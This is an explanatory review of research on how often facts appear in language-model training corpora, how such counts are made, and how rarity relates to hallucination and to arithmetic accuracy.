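# Rare facts, training frequency and the statistical case that language models must hallucinate

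## Rare facts, training corpora and how occurrences are counted

A large language model assigns probabilities to text, which it learns from a very large body of writing. Such models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, but they often invent the birthday of an obscure person. Two lines of research link this difference to how often a fact appears in the training text. In empirical work, researchers count the occurrences of a fact and compare the count with the accuracy of the model's answers. The mathematical work concerns calibrated models, whose probabilities roughly match the frequencies in their source. Under certain conditions, a calibrated model must produce false statements at about the rate at which facts occur only once in its training data.

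Both lines of research rely on counts of facts, which are less precise than they seem when taken from a trillion words of text.

### Models, corpora and hallucinations

The pretraining corpus is the text a model first learns from. The model learns by predicting each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it, over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. This procedure does not label sentences as true or false.

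A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining and had no further training. It continues text, so after the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" it supplies a date, whether or not the corpus contained the right one. It does this because a date normally follows such words.

Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on instructions, human preferences between answers, or rewards for good results. A common aim is to reduce false answers.

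A hallucination is a plausible false statement produced by a model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Some researchers also use the word for summaries or translations that depart from a document the user has supplied, but the research on rare facts concerns cases where the model has no document to consult.

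The theory depends on a distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts. An arbitrary fact is one that nobody could infer from other facts or from a rule. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example that a certain Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain shop last Tuesday. A systematic fact follows from a rule that a model can learn, for example that 572 is smaller than 120,523. A model can get this comparison right without having seen that pair of numbers. A model that gets it wrong has learned the rule badly, and many researchers would call the mistake a reasoning error rather than a hallucination.

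Many facts fall between these poles. A person's native language can't be deduced from their birthplace, but the birthplace makes some guesses much better than others. Arbitrary facts cause trouble when they are also rare. The name of a country's capital is about as arbitrary as a birthday, but models seldom get capitals wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, say this is because every capital appears many times in the training data.

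### Zipf's law and a toy corpus

Most distinct facts are rare because of a pattern that linguists noticed in word counts, known as Zipf's law. The frequency of an item in natural text is roughly proportional to one divided by its frequency rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often.

Names follow a similar pattern. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data. They found a few very common names and a long tail of much less common ones. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Towns, minor officials and people who wrote a single article appear far less often than Luxembourg,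 and some names appear only once.

A toy corpus makes the proportions concrete. Suppose that the world holds exactly one million facts, that the fact of rank *r* has a probability proportional to 1/*r*, and that the corpus consists of ten million mentions, each an independent draw. The probabilities have to add up to one, so each 1/*r* needs dividing by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000, which is about 14.39. The expected number of mentions of the fact of rank *r* is then

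10,000,000 / (14.39 × *r*) ≈ 695,000 / *r*.

The most common fact appears about 695,000 times, the thousandth about 695 times, and the millionth 0.7 times. The top thousand facts, 0.1% of the list, account for 52% of all mentions. About 930,000 facts have an expected count below ten, and together they make up less than a fifth of the mentions.

An expected count of 0.7 is an average over all the corpora one might draw. The rarest fact is absent from about half of them and appears once or a few times in the rest. A fact with expected count *m* is absent with probability approximately e^(−*m*) and appears exactly once with probability approximately *m*·e^(−*m*). Summing these probabilities over the whole list gives about 237,000 facts that never appear and about 262,000 that appear exactly once, which are called singletons (or "monofacts" in some papers). The absent facts enter the theory through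 the missing mass, which is the probability that the next mention drawn from the source would be of one of them.

So half of the facts in this example appear in the training data once or not at all. Facts with two, five or twenty mentions are also part of the long tail, but the model has trained on more than one mention of each, so a result about one group does not necessarily apply to the other.

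Unlike real text, the toy corpus has a finite list of facts, so more text eventually covers them all. With a hundred million mentions instead of ten million, fewer than a thousand singletons would remain. Real text keeps introducing new people and events as it grows. Kalai and Vempala point out that a constant fraction of entities in data like this often appears exactly once, even as the dataset gets larger. Corpus makers also remove duplicate pages, which must turn some facts with several copies into singletons.

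How rare a fact must be to count as "long-tail" is a matter of convention. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) found no agreed definition in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, and some researchers count tokens while others count entities or documents.

### Searching for strings

In the toy corpus, every mention is labeled with the fact it conveys. A real corpus contains only text, so a researcher who wants to know how often it conveys that Dante was born in Florence has to decide which strings to count.

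The simplest way to count occurrences is to search for an exact phrase. Until recently this was impractical for long phrases in large corpora, because the usual tool was an n-gram table, which lists every sequence of *n* tokens with its count. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of five-token sequences alone would fill 28 terabytes. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) replaced the table with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are adjacent in this list, so the program can calculate the count from the places of the first and last. The index uses seven bytes per token, and counting a phrase of any length in the 1.4-trillion-token corpus takes under 20 milliseconds on average.

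Even an exact count of a string can badly misstate how often the fact appears. A search for "Dante was born in Florence" misses "Florence was the poet's birthplace" and every other paraphrase. The index also stores tokens rather than words, which causes smaller problems. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives the example of "Manifesto", which one tokenizer splits into "Man", "if" and "esto", so the word behaves like a three-part phrase.

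Searching for two strings near each other, such as "Dante" and "Florence", finds some paraphrases that a search for an exact sentence would miss. Infini-gram supports such queries, but *Counting Clues* (2025) lists three limits: the two strings must lie within 1,000 tokens of each other, the count is only an estimate if either string occurs more than 500,000 times, and a clause can combine at most four alternative names. These limits do little harm when the fact is common. Failed queries are a more awkward problem for rare facts, because a query that fails for technical reasons looks the same as one that finds no mentions. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), which scores sentences by how often their subject and object occur together in Wikipedia, therefore records failed queries separately from true zeros.

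Names cause more trouble than any of these limits. An article about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team", and "Buffalo" is also a city and an animal. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, measured this problem on a corpus built from English Wikipedia. For 1,000 entities, they retrieved passages by several methods and had a language model judge whether each passage really mentioned the entity. As they retrieved more passages, precision fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search for the standard name and to 27% for a case-insensitive search that also included known aliases. Adding aliases is the obvious way to catch missed mentions, but here it brought in many false matches.

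### Linking entities and counting documents

Entity linking tries to identify which person, place or thing each name in a passage refers to before occurrences are counted. A program tags each name with a unique identifier from a database such as Wikidata, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" receive the same identifier and the two Buffalos receive different ones.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, applied this to 2.1 terabytes of training text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it. They then took questions from standard quiz datasets, identified the main entity in each question and in its answer, and counted the documents on both entities' lists. For the question "Where was Dante born?", a "relevant document" is one that mentions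 both Dante and Florence. Much of the evidence on factual recall uses this relevant document count.

Counting only documents that contain both entities turned out to be necessary. Among questions whose two entities occur together in fewer than five documents, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy did not track the count of either entity alone. Across all questions, accuracy does rise with these single-entity counts, but only because common entities tend to share documents with many others.

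A document can still mention Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. To see how often this happens, the team drew 300 questions and, for each, read one randomly chosen document that the program had linked to it. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something useful, and the remaining 40% contained nothing relevant. If those proportions held at every frequency, a count of ten would include about three documents that give the answer, but it is unclear whether they hold. A single wrong link hardly matters in a count of ten thousand, but it turns a zero into a one for a fact that the corpus never states. The team also read only documents that the program had found, so the check provides no estimate of how many the program missed.

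The researchers in this study also discarded questions with no relevant documents, reasonably judging that a linking error was the likely cause. Their lowest group therefore starts at one document, and the comparison leaves out facts absent from the corpus, which are the ones the theorems concern.

*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts occurrences more strictly, requiring both entities to appear in the same sentence and assuming that the sentence then states the fact. This should remove many accidental pairings, but it misses facts spread over two sentences or expressed with a pronoun. To include pronouns, Gottesman and colleagues combined Wikipedia's own hyperlinks, an entity linker, and a program that works out what "he" or "the team" refers to. Precision stayed above 97%. Resolving pronouns made little measurable difference, though this may be an artefact of the test, since a judge who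 sees only one passage often cannot tell who "he" is either. Annotating 3.6 billion tokens, around a thousandth of what OLMo 2 trained on, took five days on eight high-end graphics processors.

Even with perfect entity linking, it would be unclear whether to count mentions of an entity under all its names or only under the name used in the question. An entity count merges all the names, but models do not fully merge them. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same factual questions using different names for the same subject, such as "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". In a preliminary test with one open model, 23.7% of such pairs gave inconsistent results. Accuracy rose with both the frequency of the particular name and the frequency of the entity under all its names, so neither count is simply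 the right one.

A mention in the corpus also differs from an exposure, which is counted each time the model trains on the fact. Developers sometimes train on the same text more than once. Gottesman and colleagues trained some of their models for six passes, so those models had six exposures to each singleton.

### Open corpora and stand-ins

All of these methods require access to the training text. The following corpora are public, and developers have trained models on each of them. The sizes in gigabytes come from Kandpal and colleagues, and the document counts come from *Counting Clues*.

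| Corpus | Size | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 825 GB from 22 mainly English sources | GPT-Neo, GPT-J, Pythia |
| ROOTS | 490 GB in its English part | BLOOM |
| C4 | 305 GB of English web text | a 4.8-billion-parameter research model |
| RedPajama | 931 million documents, 1.4 trillion tokens | RedPajama-INCITE |
| Dolma 1.7 | 3.4 billion documents, 2.6 trillion tokens | OLMo |
| OLMo-mix-1124 | roughly 4 trillion tokens | OLMo 2 |

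Counts from the main corpus are valid for OLMo 2 only up to the end of its first training stage, because the second stage uses other data. Nishida and colleagues therefore tested the versions saved at that point.

No such match is possible for most widely used models. OpenAI has not released the training text of GPT-3 or GPT-4o-mini. Anyone can download the parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, but the companies disclose little about the training data. Researchers who study these models have to use a stand-in for the training data.

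The most common stand-in is the number of times people view the subject's Wikipedia page. This number is easy to obtain and available for any model. However, it measures readers' interest rather than the amount of text, and it contains no information about the answer. For example, a footballer's page may get many views even though almost nobody writes about the player's birthplace. When Gottesman and colleagues compared several indicators on their own models, the number of passages containing both subject and answer tracked accuracy better than page views did.

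The alternative is to count in an open corpus that resembles the closed one. For GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues used OpenWebText, a 39-gigabyte collection of pages linked from Reddit, and scaled the counts up to the presumed size of OpenAI's data. They kept these results in an appendix because of the uncertainty. Their comparison of five corpora lends the approach some support, since ranking quiz questions by relevant document count gave similar orders in each, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

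That agreement is in the rank order of facts, not their counts, and it comes from a quiz dataset that mostly asks about facts with between a hundred and a hundred thousand relevant documents. It supports the claim that a fact common in one web corpus is common in another. It is much weaker evidence about facts that appear only once, and no substitute corpus can establish whether a closed corpus contains a particular birthday three times, once or not at all.

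## Factual recall against the number of relevant documents

A researcher who knows how many documents are relevant to each quiz question can sort the questions by that count and see how accuracy changes from rare facts to common ones. Kandpal and colleagues, in a 2022 preprint, were among the first to do this with the models' own training text. Most later work on rare facts starts from their result, including work that disputes parts of it.

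### The founding result

The team used two standard question sets, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and Natural Questions (queries people typed into Google). When their linking program, DBpedia Spotlight, found several entities in a question, they kept the one that appeared with the answer in the most documents. Choosing the largest count probably makes some facts look more common than they are.

The experiments used two families of models with public training data. The GPT-Neo models have between 125 million and 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The BLOOM models have between 560 million and 176 billion. Each prompt contained four solved examples before the question, and the model's answer had to match an accepted answer exactly to count as correct.

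Every model was more accurate on questions with more relevant documents. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about ten thousand, an average gain of ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. The pattern was the same on Natural Questions, but accuracy was lower. Model size also affected accuracy, with the largest BLOOM model over four times as accurate as the smallest on TriviaQA questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents.

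If the gain of ten points per tenfold increase held as the corpus grew, five times as much text would add about seven points. Kandpal and colleagues therefore expected moderately larger datasets to help little.

Kandpal and colleagues used human accuracy to test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. Five annotators had answered the same Natural Questions items with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the researchers could score one annotator's answers against those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The GPT-Neo models roughly followed the human pattern when given the right Wikipedia paragraph. The researchers suggest this may be because rare entities attract simpler questions and have shorter articles.

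This is good evidence that the rare questions are not confusing or badly posed. It is weaker evidence about memory, because the annotators could look up the answers, and a fact that is easy to find on a page can still be hard to learn.

The paper's best-known number is an extrapolation. The paper plots BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of the model's parameter count. A straight line fits the points very well (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Extended upward, the line reaches human accuracy at more than 10¹⁸ parameters, about six million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The paper's introduction instead gives the figure as one quadrillion, or 10¹⁵.

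The thousandfold discrepancy is not much larger than the method's own uncertainty. The line is fitted to BLOOM models that differ in size by a factor of about 300, then extrapolated by nearly seven more orders of magnitude. If the true slope were a fifth steeper, the required model would be about thirteen times smaller. Other model families and question sets gave different estimates, although all of them called for far larger models.

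### Page views and popularity ranks

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views, so they could include GPT-3. They built the PopQA dataset by drawing facts at random from Wikidata and using fixed templates to turn them into about 14,000 questions. The questions cover 16 relations, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. Existing question sets mostly concern well-known subjects, while PopQA also covers much less popular ones.

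The researchers tested ten models, ranging from 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3. The best GPT-3 version answered 35% of the questions correctly, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model answered 25% correctly. The models were more accurate on popular subjects in almost every relation. The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and a correct answer was about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model and about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 version.

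A correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation between individual questions unexplained. Kandpal and colleagues' curves show much less scatter because each point averages hundreds of questions or more. Popularity predicts a model's average accuracy on a group of facts well, but it is only a mediocre predictor of whether any single answer is correct.

Some correct answers were guesses. A person's name often suggests their nationality, and a model that always answers "red" to questions about color will sometimes be right. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy was least correlated with popularity in relations of this kind, such as country and sport, where it was often high. For directors and authors, accuracy was lower and the larger models' results depended more on popularity.

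On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that scaling barely helps on rare facts, whereas Kandpal and colleagues called it highly beneficial. Their results conflict less than their conclusions. A gain of four points over a roughly thirtyfold increase in size is real but very slow, and extrapolating such a slow gain leads to a model of absurd size. The comparison also puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because its prompts contained no solved examples (to save money) while the other models' prompts contained fifteen.

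Unlike both earlier studies, *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) distinguished wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. The researchers wrote 18,171 questions from databases of films, books and academic work and from DBpedia, which is extracted from Wikipedia. For each type of entity, they ranked the entries by popularity, using votes or views where available and the number of recorded facts or works otherwise. The "head" is the top entries that together account for a third of all popularity, the "torso" accounts for the next third, and the "tail" for the rest. By this definition, over 99.9% of film titles belong to the tail.

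The models were prompted to answer "unsure" when they lacked confidence. ChatGPT graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 98% of a sample of 840. The table gives percentages of all questions in each group, with empty answers counted as "unsure".

| Group | GPT-4 right | GPT-4 wrong | GPT-4 unsure | Llama 2 70B right | Llama 2 70B wrong | Llama 2 70B unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
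| Head | 40.3 | 23.3 | 36.4 | 16.2 | 30.3 | 53.5 |
| Torso | 33.4 | 19.7 | 46.9 | 13.2 | 33.0 | 53.8 |
| Tail | 19.0 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about tail entities than about head entities, because it declined to answer far more often. When it did answer, it was wrong 37% of the time for head entities and 46% for tail entities. Llama 2 declined only slightly more often for tail entities, and its error rate among attempted answers rose from 65% to 86%. So a drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean an equal rise in hallucination.

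Popularity was also far from sufficient for a correct answer. GPT-4 got only 46% of questions right about the most popular tenth of head entities. Its accuracy on head entities was 59% in the film questions but 16% in the academic ones, which suggests that even the head entities in an obscure field are fairly obscure. The popularity of the relation, as opposed to the entity, had no consistent effect.

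### Later models and the quintillion-parameter forecast

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Kandpal and colleagues' extrapolation with the same questions and newer models. Indirect evidence suggests that 10¹⁸ parameters was far too high as a forecast. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 81% of a set of long-tail questions, such as how many Premier League goals Jihai Sun scored. Google does not disclose the model's size, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates from the model's factual knowledge that it is equivalent to an open model of about three trillion parameters, with a plausible range of roughly one to ten trillion. Even the top of that range is 100,000 times smaller than 10¹⁸.

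This comparison is loose because nobody has counted the relevant documents for the FlagEval questions in Gemini's training data. A fact with fifty relevant documents in BLOOM's corpus may have many more in a larger one, so newer models may have had more chances to learn it.

Li, of the company Pine AI, also provides the broadest evidence on whether factual recall still improves with model size. He tested 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, again close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.91). Newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size. Better training methods have made small models much stronger at reasoning, but apparently have not increased the number of arbitrary facts they can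 store.

Within a single level of obscurity, accuracy followed an S-curve as models grew. It was flat while models were too small to recall the facts, then rose steeply, then flattened again once they could recall nearly all of them. A tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by 7 points at the easiest level, 30 at the fourth and 2 at the hardest. If BLOOM was near the bottom of such a curve for rare facts, extending a straight line through its results would greatly overestimate the model size needed.

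Li's levels don't prove this, however, because he set each question's level by which of six reference models could answer it. A 235-billion-parameter model answered the fourth-level questions and a 32-billion-parameter model did not, so part of the steep rise between those sizes comes from how he sorted the questions.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted an S-curve to both size and rarity. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. Software called SourceVerify compared each reference with bibliographic databases, and another model judged its relevance. (The first author co-founded SourceVerify, and his colleagues tested its accuracy without him.) For 16 models with known sizes and a standard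 architecture, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19),

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. The ratio of the two coefficients implies that a tenfold larger model makes up for a topic about 1,600 times rarer.

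DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a publicly known size at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need around 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, a small difference for this kind of estimate. Both figures are tens of thousands of times smaller than 10¹⁸.

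The models could choose which references to give, though, and presumably gave those they recalled best, whereas a quiz question requires one particular fact. The topic count also combines two effects, since a topic with 32 works offers both less text to learn from than a larger topic and only 32 fully relevant references to name. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the two effects.

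The quintillion figure is therefore best read as a sign of how slowly BLOOM improved on rare facts. The weaker claim, that learning rarer facts takes disproportionately larger models, has held up.

### Whether the slope has flattened

When accuracy follows an S-curve, it is hard to distinguish a flatter curve from a shifted one. Suppose that a larger model has the same curve as a smaller one, shifted toward rarer facts. Its accuracy on common facts is then already near the maximum, so a test of mostly common facts shows little dependence on frequency, even though the dependence remains for rarer facts. The evidence from newer models fits such a shift better than a general flattening, although the best data come from models well below the frontier.

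In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the document-count analysis on a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, using 1,197 facts, each in 12 languages. The correlation between the logarithm of the document count and the probability of a correct answer was already 0.95 after about 125 billion training tokens, and was 0.93 after about 1.7 trillion, at the last saved version they studied.

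The same study tested how well the count alone predicts whether the model answers a question correctly. For English, the best rule was to predict success for any fact with at least 108 documents, and it was right 82% of the time. That is only slightly better than predicting success for every fact, since the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly.

The curve has moved in frontier models, but most of them still show it. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) measured the accuracy of long texts that models wrote about entities of differing popularity. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on popular (head) entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 on obscure (tail) ones, and the smaller Llama and Qwen models did worse on the tail. Smith and colleagues found that 37 of their 38 models gave better references for common topics, with a median rank correlation of 0.55.

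Grok 3 was the exception, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly another, with a correlation of 0.02. The researchers attribute the DeepSeek result to a ceiling, since nearly all of its references were correct whatever the topic. But a ceiling can't explain every topic, because the model scored only 0.43 on the rarest one. More likely, most of the 24 topics are now too easy for this model for its scores to show a slope.

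*Beyond Questions* (2026) found a less consistent pattern. It divided 600 entities into three popularity groups and measured precision (the share of a model's statements that were right) and recall (the share of known facts that it produced). DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures as popularity rose. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 34% to 47%, but its precision fell from 69% to 62%. Llama 4 Scout's recall was about 9% in every group. These results show that a model can recall more facts about popular entities while a larger share of its statements are wrong. They are weaker evidence about training frequency, because the popularity groups depend on how many statements Wikidata holds about each entity.

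In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue that the slope now has a different source. They tested separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can produce the fact when asked. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave the model the passage leading up to the fact, about a hundred words on average, and asked it to supply the missing name or date. If the model usually succeeded, they counted the fact as "encoded". To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four ordinary questions, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject.

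GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts. In frontier models, the gap between popular and rare facts was a few percentage points for encoding but often exceeded 25% for recall. Reasoning before answering helped the models recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not produce directly, especially rare ones.

If this is right, rarity no longer limits what frontier models store, at least for facts in Wikipedia, and mostly limits what they can retrieve. But the study's design may exaggerate this contrast. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded once on either of two heavily prompted tasks, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. A hundred words of context may also help a model infer an answer it has not stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Wikipedia is an easy case, since developers value it as training text, and models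 might still not store a fact that appears once on an obscure web page.

### Other explanations for the correlation

Common and rare facts differ in many ways besides their counts. The main studies controlled for different things:

| Study | Measure of frequency | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | documents with both entities | human readers; models with the right paragraph; counts of each entity alone |
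| Mallen and colleagues | page views of the subject | separate analysis of each relation; alternative question templates |
| Sun and colleagues | votes, views or recorded facts | equal numbers of questions per template in each group; an "unsure" option |
| Liu and colleagues | documents with both names | the same facts in 12 languages |
| Smith and colleagues | scholarly works on the topic | checks against databases; citation counts |
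| Calderon and colleagues | visits to the Wikipedia page | completion in the original context; web search to remove ambiguous questions |

The type of question is the easiest difference to remove. If most questions about rare facts asked for directors and most about common facts asked for countries, accuracy would be lower on rare facts for reasons unrelated to frequency. Sun and colleagues prevented this by using every template equally often in each popularity group, and Mallen and colleagues analyzed each relation separately. In both studies, accuracy still fell as popularity decreased.

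Guessing is harder to rule out. A model that knows nothing about a painter may still answer "Paris", which will be right more often than an obscure village. Common answers also tend to appear in more documents alongside any given subject, so lucky guesses can produce some of the correlation between document count and accuracy. For the rarest questions in Kandpal and colleagues' study, the count of the answer entity alone did not predict accuracy. This counts against guessing as the explanation for those questions, but the check doesn't cover common facts.

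Wrong labels are a serious problem in the tail, where few people correct the databases. Li found that about 12% of his questions about obscure Wikidata entities named their subject ambiguously. In a more varied batch of obscure candidate facts, 33–46% failed a check against independent web sources. If all those answers were wrong and stayed in the test, a model that knew every fact would score only 54–67%. Li filtered his questions before the main analysis, and removing another 89 suspect ones hardly changed his results. PopQA accepts only the answers that Wikidata lists, so a correct answer can be marked wrong if the entry is incomplete.

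Shared names cause a related difficulty even when the label is right. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. We can't tell from this answer whether GPT-4 lacked the fact or confused the two books.

Two facts with equal counts can differ in how much a model could learn from them, depending on how the text is worded. Gottesman and colleagues found that their one-billion-parameter model was more accurate when the training text mentioned both entities by name. Badhe and colleagues point out that tokenizers split rare names into more pieces than common ones, which may make a rare name harder to learn regardless of how often it appears. The OLMo model answered many questions correctly even in languages where the fact hardly appeared, apparently because it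 had learned the fact from English text.

Counting errors usually weaken the measured correlation. If a program miscounts at random, some common facts end up in the rare groups and some rare facts in the common groups, which makes the groups more alike and the measured slope flatter than the true one. Popularity measures can be very noisy. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.29 between how often entities appear in Wikidata and how often they appear in Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. Random error is therefore unlikely to have produced the slope, but it could easily hide the slope's shape among facts with one, two or five mentions.

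Refusals affect newer models most. An assistant that declines to answer obscure questions scores lower on rare facts, even if it knows some of the answers. Li suspects this explains why recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus score lower than earlier ones. Refusals can't account for the original result, which came from base models.

None of these alternatives seems to explain the whole pattern, which appears across different question sets, popularity measures and model families. Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern within topics, where the larger of two Llama models gave correct references to less-cited papers. The correct references from the eight-billion-parameter model had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

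Even a perfect count of relevant documents would not show why models recall common facts more easily. A fact that appears in ten thousand documents also appears in more varied wording and better sources than a rare one, and it is connected to more of the other facts the model learns. Any of these could make it easier to recall. Researchers cannot separate these effects by observing counts alone. They have to change the training text, as Kandpal and colleagues began to do when they retrained a model without the documents relevant to certain questions.

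## Arithmetic accuracy against the frequency of numbers and terms

Unlike a birthday, the product 23 × 18 is a systematic fact, because it follows from a rule that applies equally to common and uncommon numbers. A model that has learned the rule should be about as accurate with uncommon numbers as with common ones. The theorem about facts seen once does not apply to systematic facts.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that some language models of the early 2020s were far more accurate on arithmetic problems whose numbers were common in the training text. The correlation is strong. But common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to calculate with, so frequency may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

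### The experiments on the Pile

The team tested two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, all trained on the Pile. They split the corpus at spaces and counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared. They also counted how often terms such as 23 and 414, or 24 and "hours", appeared within five words of each other. These counts include every use of a number, so a "24" in a date counts as much as one in a multiplication table.

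The researchers tested the models on eleven tasks. Two were ordinary multiplication and addition, where the first number had at most two digits and the second ranged from 1 to 50. Two more replaced the name of the operation with "#", so the model had to infer from solved examples whether "#" meant plus or times. The other seven were conversions between units of time. Each prompt contained between 0 and 16 solved examples, and the researchers averaged results over five random choices of examples.

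They summarized each result as a performance gap:

Δ = accuracy on the most common 10% of terms − accuracy on the least common 10%.

For multiplication, the researchers counted how often each of about a hundred numbers used as the first factor appears in the Pile, then measured GPT-J's accuracy on each number. For 23, they asked for 23 × 1, 23 × 2 and so on up to 23 × 50, and took the share of correct answers as the accuracy. The gap is the average accuracy for the ten most frequent numbers minus the average for the ten least frequent. With two solved examples in the prompt, it was 77.6 percentage points.

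The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in percent and the gap, in percentage points, between its accuracy for the ten most common numbers and the ten least common. In the conversion tasks, a number's rank depends on how often it appears near the unit of time. GPT-J answered only 35.9% of the multiplication problems correctly. A gap of 77.6 points means its accuracy was at least 77.6% for the ten most common numbers and at most 22.4% for the ten least common.

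| Task | Accuracy, 2 examples | Gap, 2 examples | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Multiplication written "#" | 3.1 | 14.1 | 11.0 | 39.6 |
| Addition written "#" | 7.8 | 18.1 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| Hours to minutes | 19.4 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 80.1 |
| Weeks to days | 13.1 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 22.1 |
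| Decades to years | 76.5 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

There is little room for a gap when a model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, so the small gap for addition does not show that addition depends less on frequency. Some conversion results are also noisy, because each group contains only about ten numbers. For converting weeks to days, the gap fell from 70.6 points with eight examples to 22.1 with sixteen, while accuracy hardly changed.

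For multiplication with two examples, the accuracy gap grew to 89.9 points when the researchers ranked problems by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer. This ranking is closer to counting how often the fact itself appeared, and the result is consistent with GPT-J having memorized many products instead of calculating them. It doesn't prove this, because pairs such as 2 and 4 appear together for many reasons and also belong to the easiest problems.

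Even the least common numbers in this study appear in the Pile on the order of millions of times, whereas the rare facts in the document-count studies have fewer than ten relevant documents. The arithmetic results therefore measure how well a model generalizes from plentiful data, and they can't show how it handles something it saw once.

### Small and round numbers

Under Benford's law, about 30% of naturally occurring numbers start with 1 and under 5% start with 9. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that the first digits of numbers in OLMo-mix-1124, the OLMo 2 corpus, closely match this pattern. The most common numbers under 100 are probably mostly single digits, with some round numbers such as 10 and 20.

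Small numbers are easier to multiply by. The product 3 × 17 takes one line of working, while 87 × 17 takes two partial products, several carries and a sum. Suppose the ten most common numbers were 1 to 10, and a model multiplied perfectly by one-digit numbers but failed on everything else. Its accuracy gap between the most and least common numbers would be 90 points even if frequency had no effect.

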